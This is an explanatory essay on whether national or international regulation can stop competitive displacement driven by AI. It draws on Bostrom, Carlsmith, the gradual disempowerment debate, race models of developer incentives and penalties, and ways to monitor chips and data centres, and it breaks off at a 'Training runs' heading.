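# What makes a regulation strong and universal enough to stop competitive displacement by AI

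## What competitive displacement is, and why one country's rule may not stop it

Competitive displacement happens when one kind of actor loses resources, market share or influence to another that competes harder, whether or not anyone would have chosen the result. Most of it is harmless, as when a cheaper bakery takes customers from a more expensive one. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it a matter for governments because of what actors can now give up to compete harder. A company can give up its human staff, an AI developer its safety tests and, in more speculative scenarios, a thinking machine its capacity to enjoy anything. A government can ban or tax all of this at home, but the country still has to compete with foreign rivals that the rule does not bind.

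People often conflate three kinds of competitive displacement. First, AI may displace people. As digital agents (software that pursues goals with little supervision) do more and more work at lower cost, people may lose their wages and then their influence. Second, careless AI developers may displace cautious ones, because testing and oversight take money and time. Third, some digital minds may displace others. A digital mind is a hypothetical AI system or emulated brain that may have experiences and that someone can copy. The fear is that minds with leisure, affection or consciousness will lose ground to minds that devote no resources to these things. In all three cases, a trait takes resources to maintain, and actors that do without it grow faster.

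*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, uses the rise of agriculture as a historical example of competitive displacement. Farming produces more food from a piece of land than foraging does, so farming societies could feed more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they replaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. He offers this account as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence, not as settled fact. If it is right, a band of foragers that outlawed farming among its own members would not have stopped the spread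 of farming, and would have been smaller than its neighbours when they fought over land.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of the worry about digital minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep advancing but everything people care about disappears.

The "mindless outsourcers" begin as uploads, which are human brains scanned in fine detail and run as software. Uploads copy themselves. Engineers then learn to separate out single mental faculties and connect them to faculties from other minds, and the ones that follow a common standard work together best. An upload can now rent an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic, and it can let an executive module read its goals and manage its life. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves may enjoy it, but they fall behind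 those that outsource. The result may be an immensely productive economy of modules with no conscious being in it. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because the minds would be made of silicon. He grants that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of faculties much like a human mind, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

In the second scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", minds are still conscious but lose the things that make consciousness worth having. Humour, love, games, art and friendship once helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. In the future, endless repetitive labour may be more advantageous, and selection would then favour minds that do only that.

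Bostrom argues that nothing like this has happened yet because humans are, luckily, badly adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted to maximise his offspring would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Because most people don't want that, and human children take many years to mature, the economy has grown faster than the population and left a surplus to spend on pleasure. Uploads would remove both limits. They could copy themselves almost at once, and their population could double in days or less, until average income fell to the level at which copying had to stop and little was left for hobbies.

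Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as display, the way a peacock's tail survives because only a fit bird can grow one. Lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth, and advanced minds might let an auditor inspect them instead. Many displays that take a lot of resources also have no value in themselves.

Bostrom also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". A type of mind may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the faster-growing minds use up matter and energy that could have gone to something better. Strict property rights can help prevent extinction, but they do much less to stop the shrinking share, because most of the universe's resources have no owner yet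 and the quickest claimant will get them.

Bostrom sees two ways to respond to competitive displacement. A society could prevent the leaner kinds of mind from arising, or it could change the conditions so that the valued kinds prosper. He doubts that prevention would work on its own. Error-checking can stop copying mistakes, but minds also change by learning, growing and swapping parts, often in ways nobody predicts. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure and copy themselves a thousand times to get ahead. He therefore favours changing the conditions through law and social institutions, preferably with taxes and subsidies rather than outright bans. The market would not do this unaided, because powerful competitors may steal from others or lobby for laws in their own favour, values may drift over generations, and the survival of worthwhile minds is a public good, which each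 person wants but would rather somebody else paid for.

Suppose that one country adopts such policies. They work inside its borders, but by assumption they make the country less productive than it could be, and other countries have not adopted them. Selection then starts again, this time among states instead of among individuals. The country that protects what it values falls behind, and eventually it becomes marginal, goes extinct, or repeals the policy. Bostrom adds that the repeal may come early, because a government that expects its rule to ruin it in the long run has reason to weaken the rule before any rival has overtaken it. This seems the most practical point in the paper, since a forecast of displacement, which lobbyists can supply, can be enough to make a government weaken or repeal its rule.

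Still, the argument shows only that local control fails in the long run and under sufficient pressure. Countries often keep policies that make them less competitive. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many states restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He thinks these states would be more competitive if they relaxed the restrictions, yet rivals have not displaced them. He gives two reasons why this slack may be temporary. First, societies can tolerate some waste because incomes are far above subsistence, but growth in income per head must stop eventually if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology has changed so quickly that selection has had no time to eliminate institutions poorly suited to any one stage of it. Neither reason implies when the slack would end. A national rule that reduces competitiveness only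 slightly might last for decades if rivals gain on the country slowly. But if minds can copy themselves in days, Bostrom's long run could be very short.

### How much centralisation the argument requires

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep control. He defines a singleton as a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. This is broader than world government, which is how readers often understand the word. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an all-powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that includes the means of its own enforcement and survival. It could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbs anyone's life.

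On that definition, regulation and centralisation differ by degree. A treaty that bound every state that matters, and that no member could profitably break, would already be a kind of singleton on its subject, even without a capital city or an army. Very few treaties would meet Bostrom's standard for lasting coordination, though, because the arrangement must have no competitors outside it, and nothing that develops inside it may be able to overturn its basic terms.

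Assadi reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent it.

The most obvious condition Assadi gives is a world government that bans practices which bring a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. His second is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate states hold one another to such a ban. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented small versions of this. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited licences, divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. They did the monitoring and enforcing themselves. Among states, Assadi points to the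 successful campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases show that coordination without a ruler is possible, but not that it would work if it required giving up a decisive military or economic lead, since neither the fishers nor the CFC producers were giving up anything close to that.

Assadi admits that the line between these two conditions is fuzzy. He cannot tell whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or several by the usual test, a monopoly on legitimate force. A similar worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify.

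His third condition is a strong defensive advantage. If defence is far easier than attack, a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands may have had such protection until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. This is the only way to escape competition that requires no agreement with others, and Bostrom says little about it. But it protects a community only from being destroyed. The islanders kept their way of life while farmers took over the arable land of whole continents, so the islanders' share of the world shrank, which Bostrom also counts as a loss.

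If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, then its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

To use invented numbers, someone who puts the three terms at 80, 60 and 50 per cent is committed to at least a 24 per cent chance of an unchosen future. This is a minimum because each condition only makes prevention possible. A world government, for example, could exist and still fail to act. The figure also assumes that humanity survives and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first, so Assadi scales it down to allow for the chance that either assumption fails.

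He overstates slightly when he takes the formula to mean that only a person with very confident beliefs can dismiss the possibility. The floor falls below 1 per cent if one thinks each condition is about 79 per cent likely given that the ones before it have failed, which is confident but not extreme. A low floor also proves little, because the true probability may be well above it. The formula is more useful for showing where a regulator's effort would go. Treaties and rules can change the middle term, whereas world government is remote and carries an obvious danger of global tyranny, and nobody can legislate a defensive advantage into existence.

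### What an agreement can fix

Whether coordination between states would help depends on the kind of competition they are in. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds that he thinks earlier writers had mixed up.

In a negative-sum contest, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other's, though both would rather have small arsenals and spend the money on something else. If the parties can make commitments that the others believe, an agreement solves the problem and every signatory gains. Such an agreement is hard to reach in practice, but all the parties want one.

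In the other kind of contest, good values are themselves a handicap. Many people who write about the far future assume that they are not. This idea, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can do whatever a ruthless competitor does to gain resources, and the two will differ only in how they use the resources afterwards. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no disadvantage, because both would expand, save, bargain and defend themselves in the same way. Afterwards, the utilitarian would use its resources to make happy beings, and the machine would make paperclips.

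Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main counterexample is an agent with what he calls locust-like values, which wants to grow and consume for its own sake. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even the paperclip machine wouldn't do that, because it wants the matter. The paperclip machine would also gladly sign a treaty against wasteful racing, but one cannot bargain with the locust-like agent, because it likes such racing.

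He also gives more familiar examples. An agent that will not lie or steal has fewer options than one that will. Anyone who has to protect fragile biological humans has an extra vulnerability. An agent that does not care what its successors value can skip the work of checking them. And less reflective or less cautious agents may move faster, even when they are making a mistake by their own standards.

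The race between AI developers looks like a mixture of the two. Two laboratories that would each prefer another six months of testing, but fear being second, are in a negative-sum contest, and a common rule benefits both. A developer that sincerely believes the danger is negligible loses something under the rule and gains nothing it wants, so it will stay out or cheat unless somebody penalizes it for doing so. For such actors, Carlsmith sees no remedy except to prevent or constrain the competition itself, by forbidding the creation of certain agents or limiting reproduction, technological progress or the build-up of weapons. He finds these measures frightening but concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint.

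How much value would be lost by leaving the locusts alone depends partly on facts that nobody has. One commenter on Carlsmith's published transcript put the chance that defence beats attack in space at something like 80 per cent, which would mean losing about a fifth of the future's expected value. Carlsmith reported often hearing confident claims of this kind and did not sound convinced by them. Regulators do not have to settle that question this decade, but incautious developers are already a problem.

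### Gradual disempowerment and a reply to it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could displace people, and humanity could lose control of its own institutions, without any AI system trying to seize power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people, to the extent that they do, partly because people vote and shop, but mostly because these institutions have always needed them. Wages have taken about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that mistreats all of them at once does not last.

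If AI does the work, that need disappears. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that hand decisions to machines, and states that rely on human administrators and armies lose to states that do not. These losses also reinforce one another. Companies use their new wealth to lobby for looser rules. A government funded by taxes on AI profits begins to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their labour for revenue. Bostrom's two meanings apply to humans here too. People might remain comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, or they might become unable to afford land, energy and food, which they call absolute disempowerment.

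Their remedies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to be stopgaps. Following any such rule means giving up some value, and the greater the loss, the stronger the temptation to evade the rule. If only some countries adopt the rules, people may end up with the least power in the most powerful economies. Bostrom's argument about local control therefore also applies to ordinary firms and governments.

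The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes itself as very rough, disputes the economic part of the argument. It grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own the capital and that AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, those wages may fall to subsistence because it is easy to make more AI systems. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. The post considers it more likely that a few humans will end up with nearly everything. It guesses that all humans losing power, even though engineers have made AI do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that nobody managed to align.

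The reply is strong against the claim that everyone loses, because it is hard to see how the heads of a few governments and AI companies, with honest and brilliant advisers, would all drift into powerlessness. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, since most people own little capital and are displaced on either account. Ownership may not protect even the rich. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with an enormous advantage and still lost its power to entrepreneurs. Taxing AI and paying people an income also has a drawback, because citizens come to rely on the state when it no longer needs them.

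A country that taxes more than half of AI income on its own may also lose investment to a country that taxes a tenth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that coordination should be fairly easy because only a few states lead in AI, there are not many big companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. That may be right, but the post also tries to build the best case for the opposite view. It describes a world with around 20 frontier companies, several geopolitical blocs with their own AI, and hundreds of firms adapting the products for sale, and it finds the threat more convincing than expected.

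## How strict the rule must be

A rule stops competitive displacement only if nobody can get ahead by breaking it. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping safety tests and expects to lose $6 million in penalties. It still ends up $4 million ahead of a rival that runs the tests, and it can spend that money on growing faster. The expected penalty therefore has to be at least as large as everything an actor gives up in money, speed or capability by following the rule. A smaller penalty slows displacement but doesn't stop it.

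Most laws can be less strict than this one because most people obey laws they think are fair, even when they would gain by cheating. Voluntary compliance helps here too, but competition makes it less reliable. If one developer in twenty cheats and grows faster than the rest, the compliance of the other nineteen matters less every year.

### Bans, licences, taxes and subsidies

A government can remove the advantage by banning the activity, licensing it, taxing it, or subsidising firms that do without it. If it grants licences only to firms that meet its conditions and can later withdraw them, a firm that cheats risks all its future income from the activity. Taxes and subsidies are interchangeable here because competition depends on the difference in profit between firms that do the activity and firms that don't. If skipping tests is worth 10 million, the government could close the gap with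 a tax of 10 million on untested systems, a subsidy of 10 million for tested ones, or 5 million of each.

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies because he considers a ban on his mindless outsourcers simple but crude. He assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban would give up that output. Under a tax, minds would still outsource the tasks where outsourcing brought the greatest return, and the government could set the rate high enough for the valued kinds of mind to thrive. He also sees no need to eliminate every mind that feels nothing, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. Robots that own property but have no experiences could even make conscious minds richer, by growing the economy so much that a smaller share of it is worth more. He would still consider an outright ban on creating the most dangerous types.

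A tax is also easier to enforce than a ban. Under a ban, a developer that would gain 50 million from the forbidden activity keeps all of it by cheating, so deterring it takes an expected penalty of at least 50 million. Under a tax of 10 million, the same developer can pay and lawfully keep 40 million, so cheating saves it only 10 million. A developer that would gain just 3 million will stop the activity rather than pay the tax, so cheating is worth only 3 million to it. An expected penalty of 10 million is therefore enough to deter every developer, and the regulator doesn't have to find out which ones stand to gain most.

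The drawback of a tax is that a developer with 50 to gain will pay it and carry on, because it still comes out 40 ahead. That may be tolerable when the harm depends on the amount of the activity, as when machines gradually replace human workers. If one untested system could cause a catastrophe, a tax is no use, and a ban or a strict licence makes more sense. The government must also keep raising the tax as technology makes the activity more profitable. An advantage of subsidies is that the claimant must prove it complied, whereas a fine requires the regulator to prove a breach. But the government has to pay everyone who complies, so its costs rise as compliance spreads.

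### The smallest penalty that works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of an AI race that we can use to quantify how strict the rule must be. Two developers race over many rounds to dominate a field through AI. In each round the market yields a benefit b, which the developers divide in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s. Whoever finishes the last round first wins a prize, B.

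Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use a simplified version in which the developers earn the following in each round, leaving the prize aside:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | sb/(s+1) | b/2 |

A developer facing a safe rival can subtract the upper figure from the lower one to see what it would gain by abandoning its precautions:

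sb/(s+1) − (b/2 − c) = c + b(s−1)/(2(s+1))

Here c is the money saved, and the rest is the extra market share that comes with speed. The difference is the same against an unsafe rival. The expected penalty must be at least this large in every round. It equals the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a breach, multiplied by the size of the penalty. Neither paper states this threshold. It comes from simple arithmetic on the payoffs, as do the fines below.

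Han and colleagues illustrate their model with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which makes the threshold 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The fine must then be 7 if the regulator catches one breach in five, and 28 if it catches one in twenty. An unsafe developer with a safe rival earns 2.4 a round, so a fine of 28 is almost twelve rounds of its income. Some firms could not pay that, and a foreign firm might refuse to.

The regulator can set a smaller fine if it catches more breaches, which depends largely on what it chooses to monitor. It can also set a smaller fine if it makes safety cheaper. Halving the cost of precautions to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.9 and the larger fine from 28 to 18. Public testing facilities or free safety tools could therefore replace part of the penalty, and firms have no reason to avoid them.

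Taking back the proceeds of a breach is usually not enough to deter it. In the 2019 version of the model, a developer caught in a breach loses only its income for that round. With the same numbers, and still ignoring the prize, this penalty deters a developer with a safe rival only if the regulator catches more than 58 per cent of breaches.

### What a large prize does to the threshold

Many people think the AI race matters because the winner might gain a lasting lead, which the model represents as a prize. Han and colleagues use a prize (B) of 10,000 and a race (W) of 100 rounds. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, so each gets an average of 50 a round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, an average of 150 a round. The prize therefore adds (s − ½)B/W to the threshold, where s is the unsafe developer's speed relative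 to a safe one. This adds 100 and raises the required expected penalty from 1.4 to 101.4. The fine has to be 507 if the regulator catches one breach in five and 2,028 if it catches one in twenty.

If the same race took a million rounds, the prize would add only 0.01. A penalty large enough to deter cheating in an ordinary market may therefore be far too small for the same conduct in a short race for a large prize. When the prize is that large, keeping the cheat from winning, by halting its work or barring it from using what it has built, may be more practical than trying to find the right fine.

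The model also includes a chance that an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. If this chance is 60 per cent for a developer that never takes precautions, and the developer owes its fines even after a disaster, the necessary penalty falls from 101.4 to about 10 when the rival is safe and about 30 when the rival is unsafe. An expected penalty of 20 would therefore be enough to keep developers safe if their rivals are already safe, but not to make them switch if their rivals are unsafe. This is a reason to introduce the rule before unsafe development becomes normal.

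But fear of disaster only helps if the developer feels it. A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible will still see an advantage of 101.4. The regulator has to set the penalty high enough to deter this developer, because it is the most likely to cheat.

### Where the model calls for regulation

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers to see which behaviour would spread. The developers tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. In a short race for a large prize, the outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the gain in speed.

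Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids disaster. Both would be better off safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/s. Copying, however, favours unsafe behaviour until the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, or three halves altogether. A safe developer wins half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. With s = 1.5, these formulas divide the possible races as follows:

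| Risk of disaster | What developers do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% ("innovation zone") | Cut corners, and gain on average | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% ("dilemma zone") | Cut corners, though all would gain from safety | Needed |
| Above 78% ("compliance zone") | Take precautions anyway | Unnecessary |

With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones.

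The simulations also included developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In many repeated games, such retaliation discourages cheating. In a short race it made no difference, because a cheater can win before retaliation does it much harm. This weakens the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few leading states and companies could easily police one another because they deal with each other repeatedly. Retaliation works better in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize for winning.

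Long races also reverse one of the conclusions, because developers then tend to act safely without being told to. At low levels of risk, Han and colleagues find that developers are too cautious, so less monitoring would raise welfare.

These models are idealised, as their authors say. There is little data on the AI race, nobody has measured s or B, and the model assumes a single race of fixed length. Its definition of welfare as the developers' average payoff is a bigger problem for anyone writing a rule. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster harms the other racers, but it still does not count people outside the race. That is how a 30 per cent chance of disaster can fall in the innovation zone. This may be fair if the disaster is a failed product, but if it could kill bystanders, the finding that regulation does harm at low risk no longer applies, and the case for a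 rule begins at a much lower risk.

### Sanctions, rewards and promises

In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let a safe developer slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slowed the safe developer. If the sanction was strong enough to stop the rival altogether, safe behaviour prevailed throughout the dilemma zone, even when the punisher lost as much speed as the rival. In most models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment works only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. The same sanctions also suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone, where the developers as a group would have been better off without sanctions.

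Rewards avoided that side effect. A safe developer could speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff, though this again slowed the giver down. Such help works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. For example, if the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, developers that reward others can compete with unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 per cent, whereas ordinary safe developers can do so only above 78 per cent. But developers that accept help and give none do better than those that give it, so helping stays rare. Sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards in most of the dilemma zone.

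Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. That seems reasonable for ordinary products but too lenient for a technology that may turn out to be catastrophic, because wrongly assuming that the risk is low could do much more harm than losing some innovation.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to get around the uncertainty by letting developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before the race, two developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise binds them only if both make it, and whoever breaks it faces a sanction from the other developer or from an institution such as the European Union. Nobody punishes a developer for refusing to promise. In the simulations, most developers refused when the risk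 was low, but through much of the dilemma zone they promised and kept their word. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, finds that unconditional sanctions reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but also discourage useful risk-taking, while sanctions tied to promises reduce only the unsafe behaviour. If the sanctions are weak, though, some developers promise and then break their word.

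This is a risky substitute for a compulsory rule because the developers that promise to act safely do so only with partners who have promised too. They cut corners against anyone else, which is why refusing brings no advantage. In a race involving dangerous AI, a single determined refuser could therefore set off the general carelessness that the promises were meant to prevent. A commitment scheme may hold its members to their promises, but a rule that has to cover everyone must also give refusers a reason to be careful.

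### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A weak rule may achieve too little. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that it can also make a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

In the model, two firms make an AI product in turn. A general developer builds a general-purpose AI system and puts some work into its safety. A specialist then adapts it, for example into a tool for doctors, and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, the firms share the revenue, and each further safety improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest example, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety when there is no regulation, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

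Suppose that a regulator requires specialists, and only specialists, to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it less safe. The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever model it receives. If they split the revenue evenly, the general developer does best by contributing nothing to safety. Its profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist pays for all the safety work and makes almost no profit. The specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum, so safety falls to 0.49. Safety also falls to 0.49 when Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over the split beforehand, although the general developer then still provides half of the product's safety and takes about 88 per cent of the revenue.

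A fall of 0.01 hardly matters, but the effect can be larger. If the firms split revenue evenly, their formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by nearly a quarter. They prove that, under their assumptions about how costs rise, some minimum reduces safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the level the firms would reach without regulation cannot reduce safety, because the firms must either meet it or not make the product.

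The remedy is to regulate both firms. When the general developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both firms would like to make this deal without regulation, but once the general developer had done its part, the specialist would profit by doing less than it promised. The rule makes the specialist's promise believable, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which firms choose performance as well as safety. The minimums that backfired were slightly below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. Those that benefited both firms put roughly equal demands on each.

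In the model, a weak rule can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for it, neither firm provides any without regulation, so a weak rule has none to reduce. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest for products such as medical tools, whose buyers already insist on safety. It is smaller for dangers that fall mostly on people other than the buyer, which include most catastrophic ones. The model also assumes that no firm breaks the rule, so even a minimum set at the right level needs a penalty sufficient to deter violations.

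### How long an incomplete rule can last

No penalty works on actors that the rule does not reach. Call the part of the world's relevant resources that lies beyond its practical reach, such as AI chips in countries that ignore it, the uncovered share. Suppose that rule-breakers hold all of it, and that their resources grow faster than everyone else's by a constant amount d each year. The ratio of their resources to the rule-keepers' then grows exponentially, and the displacement time, which is how long they need to reach half of the total, is

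T = ln((1 − u)/u) / d

where u is the uncovered share at the start. If u is 5 per cent, the rule-keepers begin with 19 times as much, and T is ln(19)/d, or 2.94/d. With d = 0.1, a growth rate ten percentage points higher, the rule-breakers reach half in 29 years. With d = 1 they do so in 2.9 years.

| Uncovered share at the start | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 139 years | 14 years | 1.4 years |
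| 5% | 294 years | 29 years | 2.9 years |
| 1% | 460 years | 46 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.1% | 691 years | 69 years | 6.9 years |

Widening coverage adds little time compared with shrinking the growth advantage of those outside the rule. Cutting the uncovered share from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would be a great diplomatic achievement, but it extends the time the rule holds only from 29 years to 46. Cutting the growth advantage by nine tenths instead extends it to 294. A rule that fails the strict test at the start of this section can still hold for centuries if the advantage it leaves is small. When the advantage is large, even 99.9 per cent coverage lasts only about seven years. A regulator that cannot reach the last few countries may do better to make compliance cheaper, or to make growth harder for those outside, than to put all its effort into getting one more country to sign.

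The formula assumes that growth is continuous, that d is constant, and that the two groups do not run into shared limits. Bostrom's uploads would eventually hit such limits. If the rule-breakers copied themselves every week while the number of rule-keepers stayed the same, the rule-breakers would go from 5 per cent of the population to half in about a month. But copies need computers, and Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could not add resources fast enough to keep up with exponential copying.

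The effect of a shared limit depends on which group it slows. If a chip shortage slows both groups equally, the times in the table do not change, but the rule-keepers' resources may start to shrink along with their share. If chipmakers refuse to supply the rule-breakers, d shrinks and may become negative, in which case displacement never happens. The rule-breakers also never reach half if their supply runs out first.

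Other departures from the assumptions make the rule more likely to fail. If an AI developer uses its own systems to speed up its research, d may rise as the developer grows. In a winner-takes-all race, a developer can go from a 5 per cent share to a dominant position in one step, and then the length of the race matters more than any growth rate. Rule-keepers who see their share shrinking can also start breaking the rule, as developers in Han and colleagues' simulations do when they copy a more successful rival. The rule may therefore collapse long before the rule-breakers could have outgrown the rule-keepers.

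## Choosing what to regulate so that breaches can be seen

The size of the penalty needed depends on how often the regulator catches a breach, which depends on what the rule covers. In September 2026 President Trump and six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which says that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had breached a commitment worded that way. It was written by someone who negotiated binding agreements for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. By contrast, inspectors could check a rule that no company may run more than 10,000 AI chips without a licence, because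 that many chips fill a building and use as much electricity as several thousand homes.

The control point is the input, activity or transaction that the rule applies to. A good one has few suppliers, is easy for outsiders to see and hard for offenders to replace, and lets the regulator undo a breach. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Control point | Suppliers | Visibility | Ways round it | Can the regulator undo a breach? |
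|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | A handful | High | Few, for now | Partly, by seizing the chips |
| Data centres | Hundreds of large ones, thousands of small ones | High for large sites, low for small ones | Many small sites linked together | Yes, by cutting the power |
| Training runs | Few at the frontier | Low without access to the chips | Smaller or scattered runs | Only until the model gets out |
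| Model weights | Few developers, then anyone with a copy | Very low | Copying a file | No, once published |
| Deployment | Very many firms | Products are visible, internal use is not | Another model, or a foreign service | Mostly, if the developer hosts the model |
| Identity and ownership of agents | One registry, any number of agents | High for registered agents only | Unregistered agents, front men | Partly, by cancelling the registration |
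| Payments | Banks and payment firms | High inside the banking system | Cryptocurrency, transfers within a firm | Often, by freezing the money |

### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Chip manufacturing is the best activity to regulate by most criteria. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms make the memory, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complicated.

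Chip control restricts harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, since the same chip can train a dangerous model or read X-rays. It also does nothing about chips that already exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further investigation.

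A million chips is 5 per cent of the total. If rule-breakers held all of them, displacement could take anywhere from a few years to several decades or more, depending on how much faster the rule-breakers grew than everyone else. There is no evidence that anybody is hoarding that many. The figure is closer to an upper limit on what somebody could be hiding, and it is small enough to make a rule on chips worth having.

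Regulators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which deliberately covers only large ones, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites can help find the rest, but only at sites above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones.

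The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as especially promising because the heat from computing is difficult to mask, but many ordinary buildings also give off heat. Electricity records are similarly ambiguous, since even a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

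A data centre is a good place to enforce a rule if inspectors can find it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can switch off the power when monitoring leaves doubts.

### Training runs

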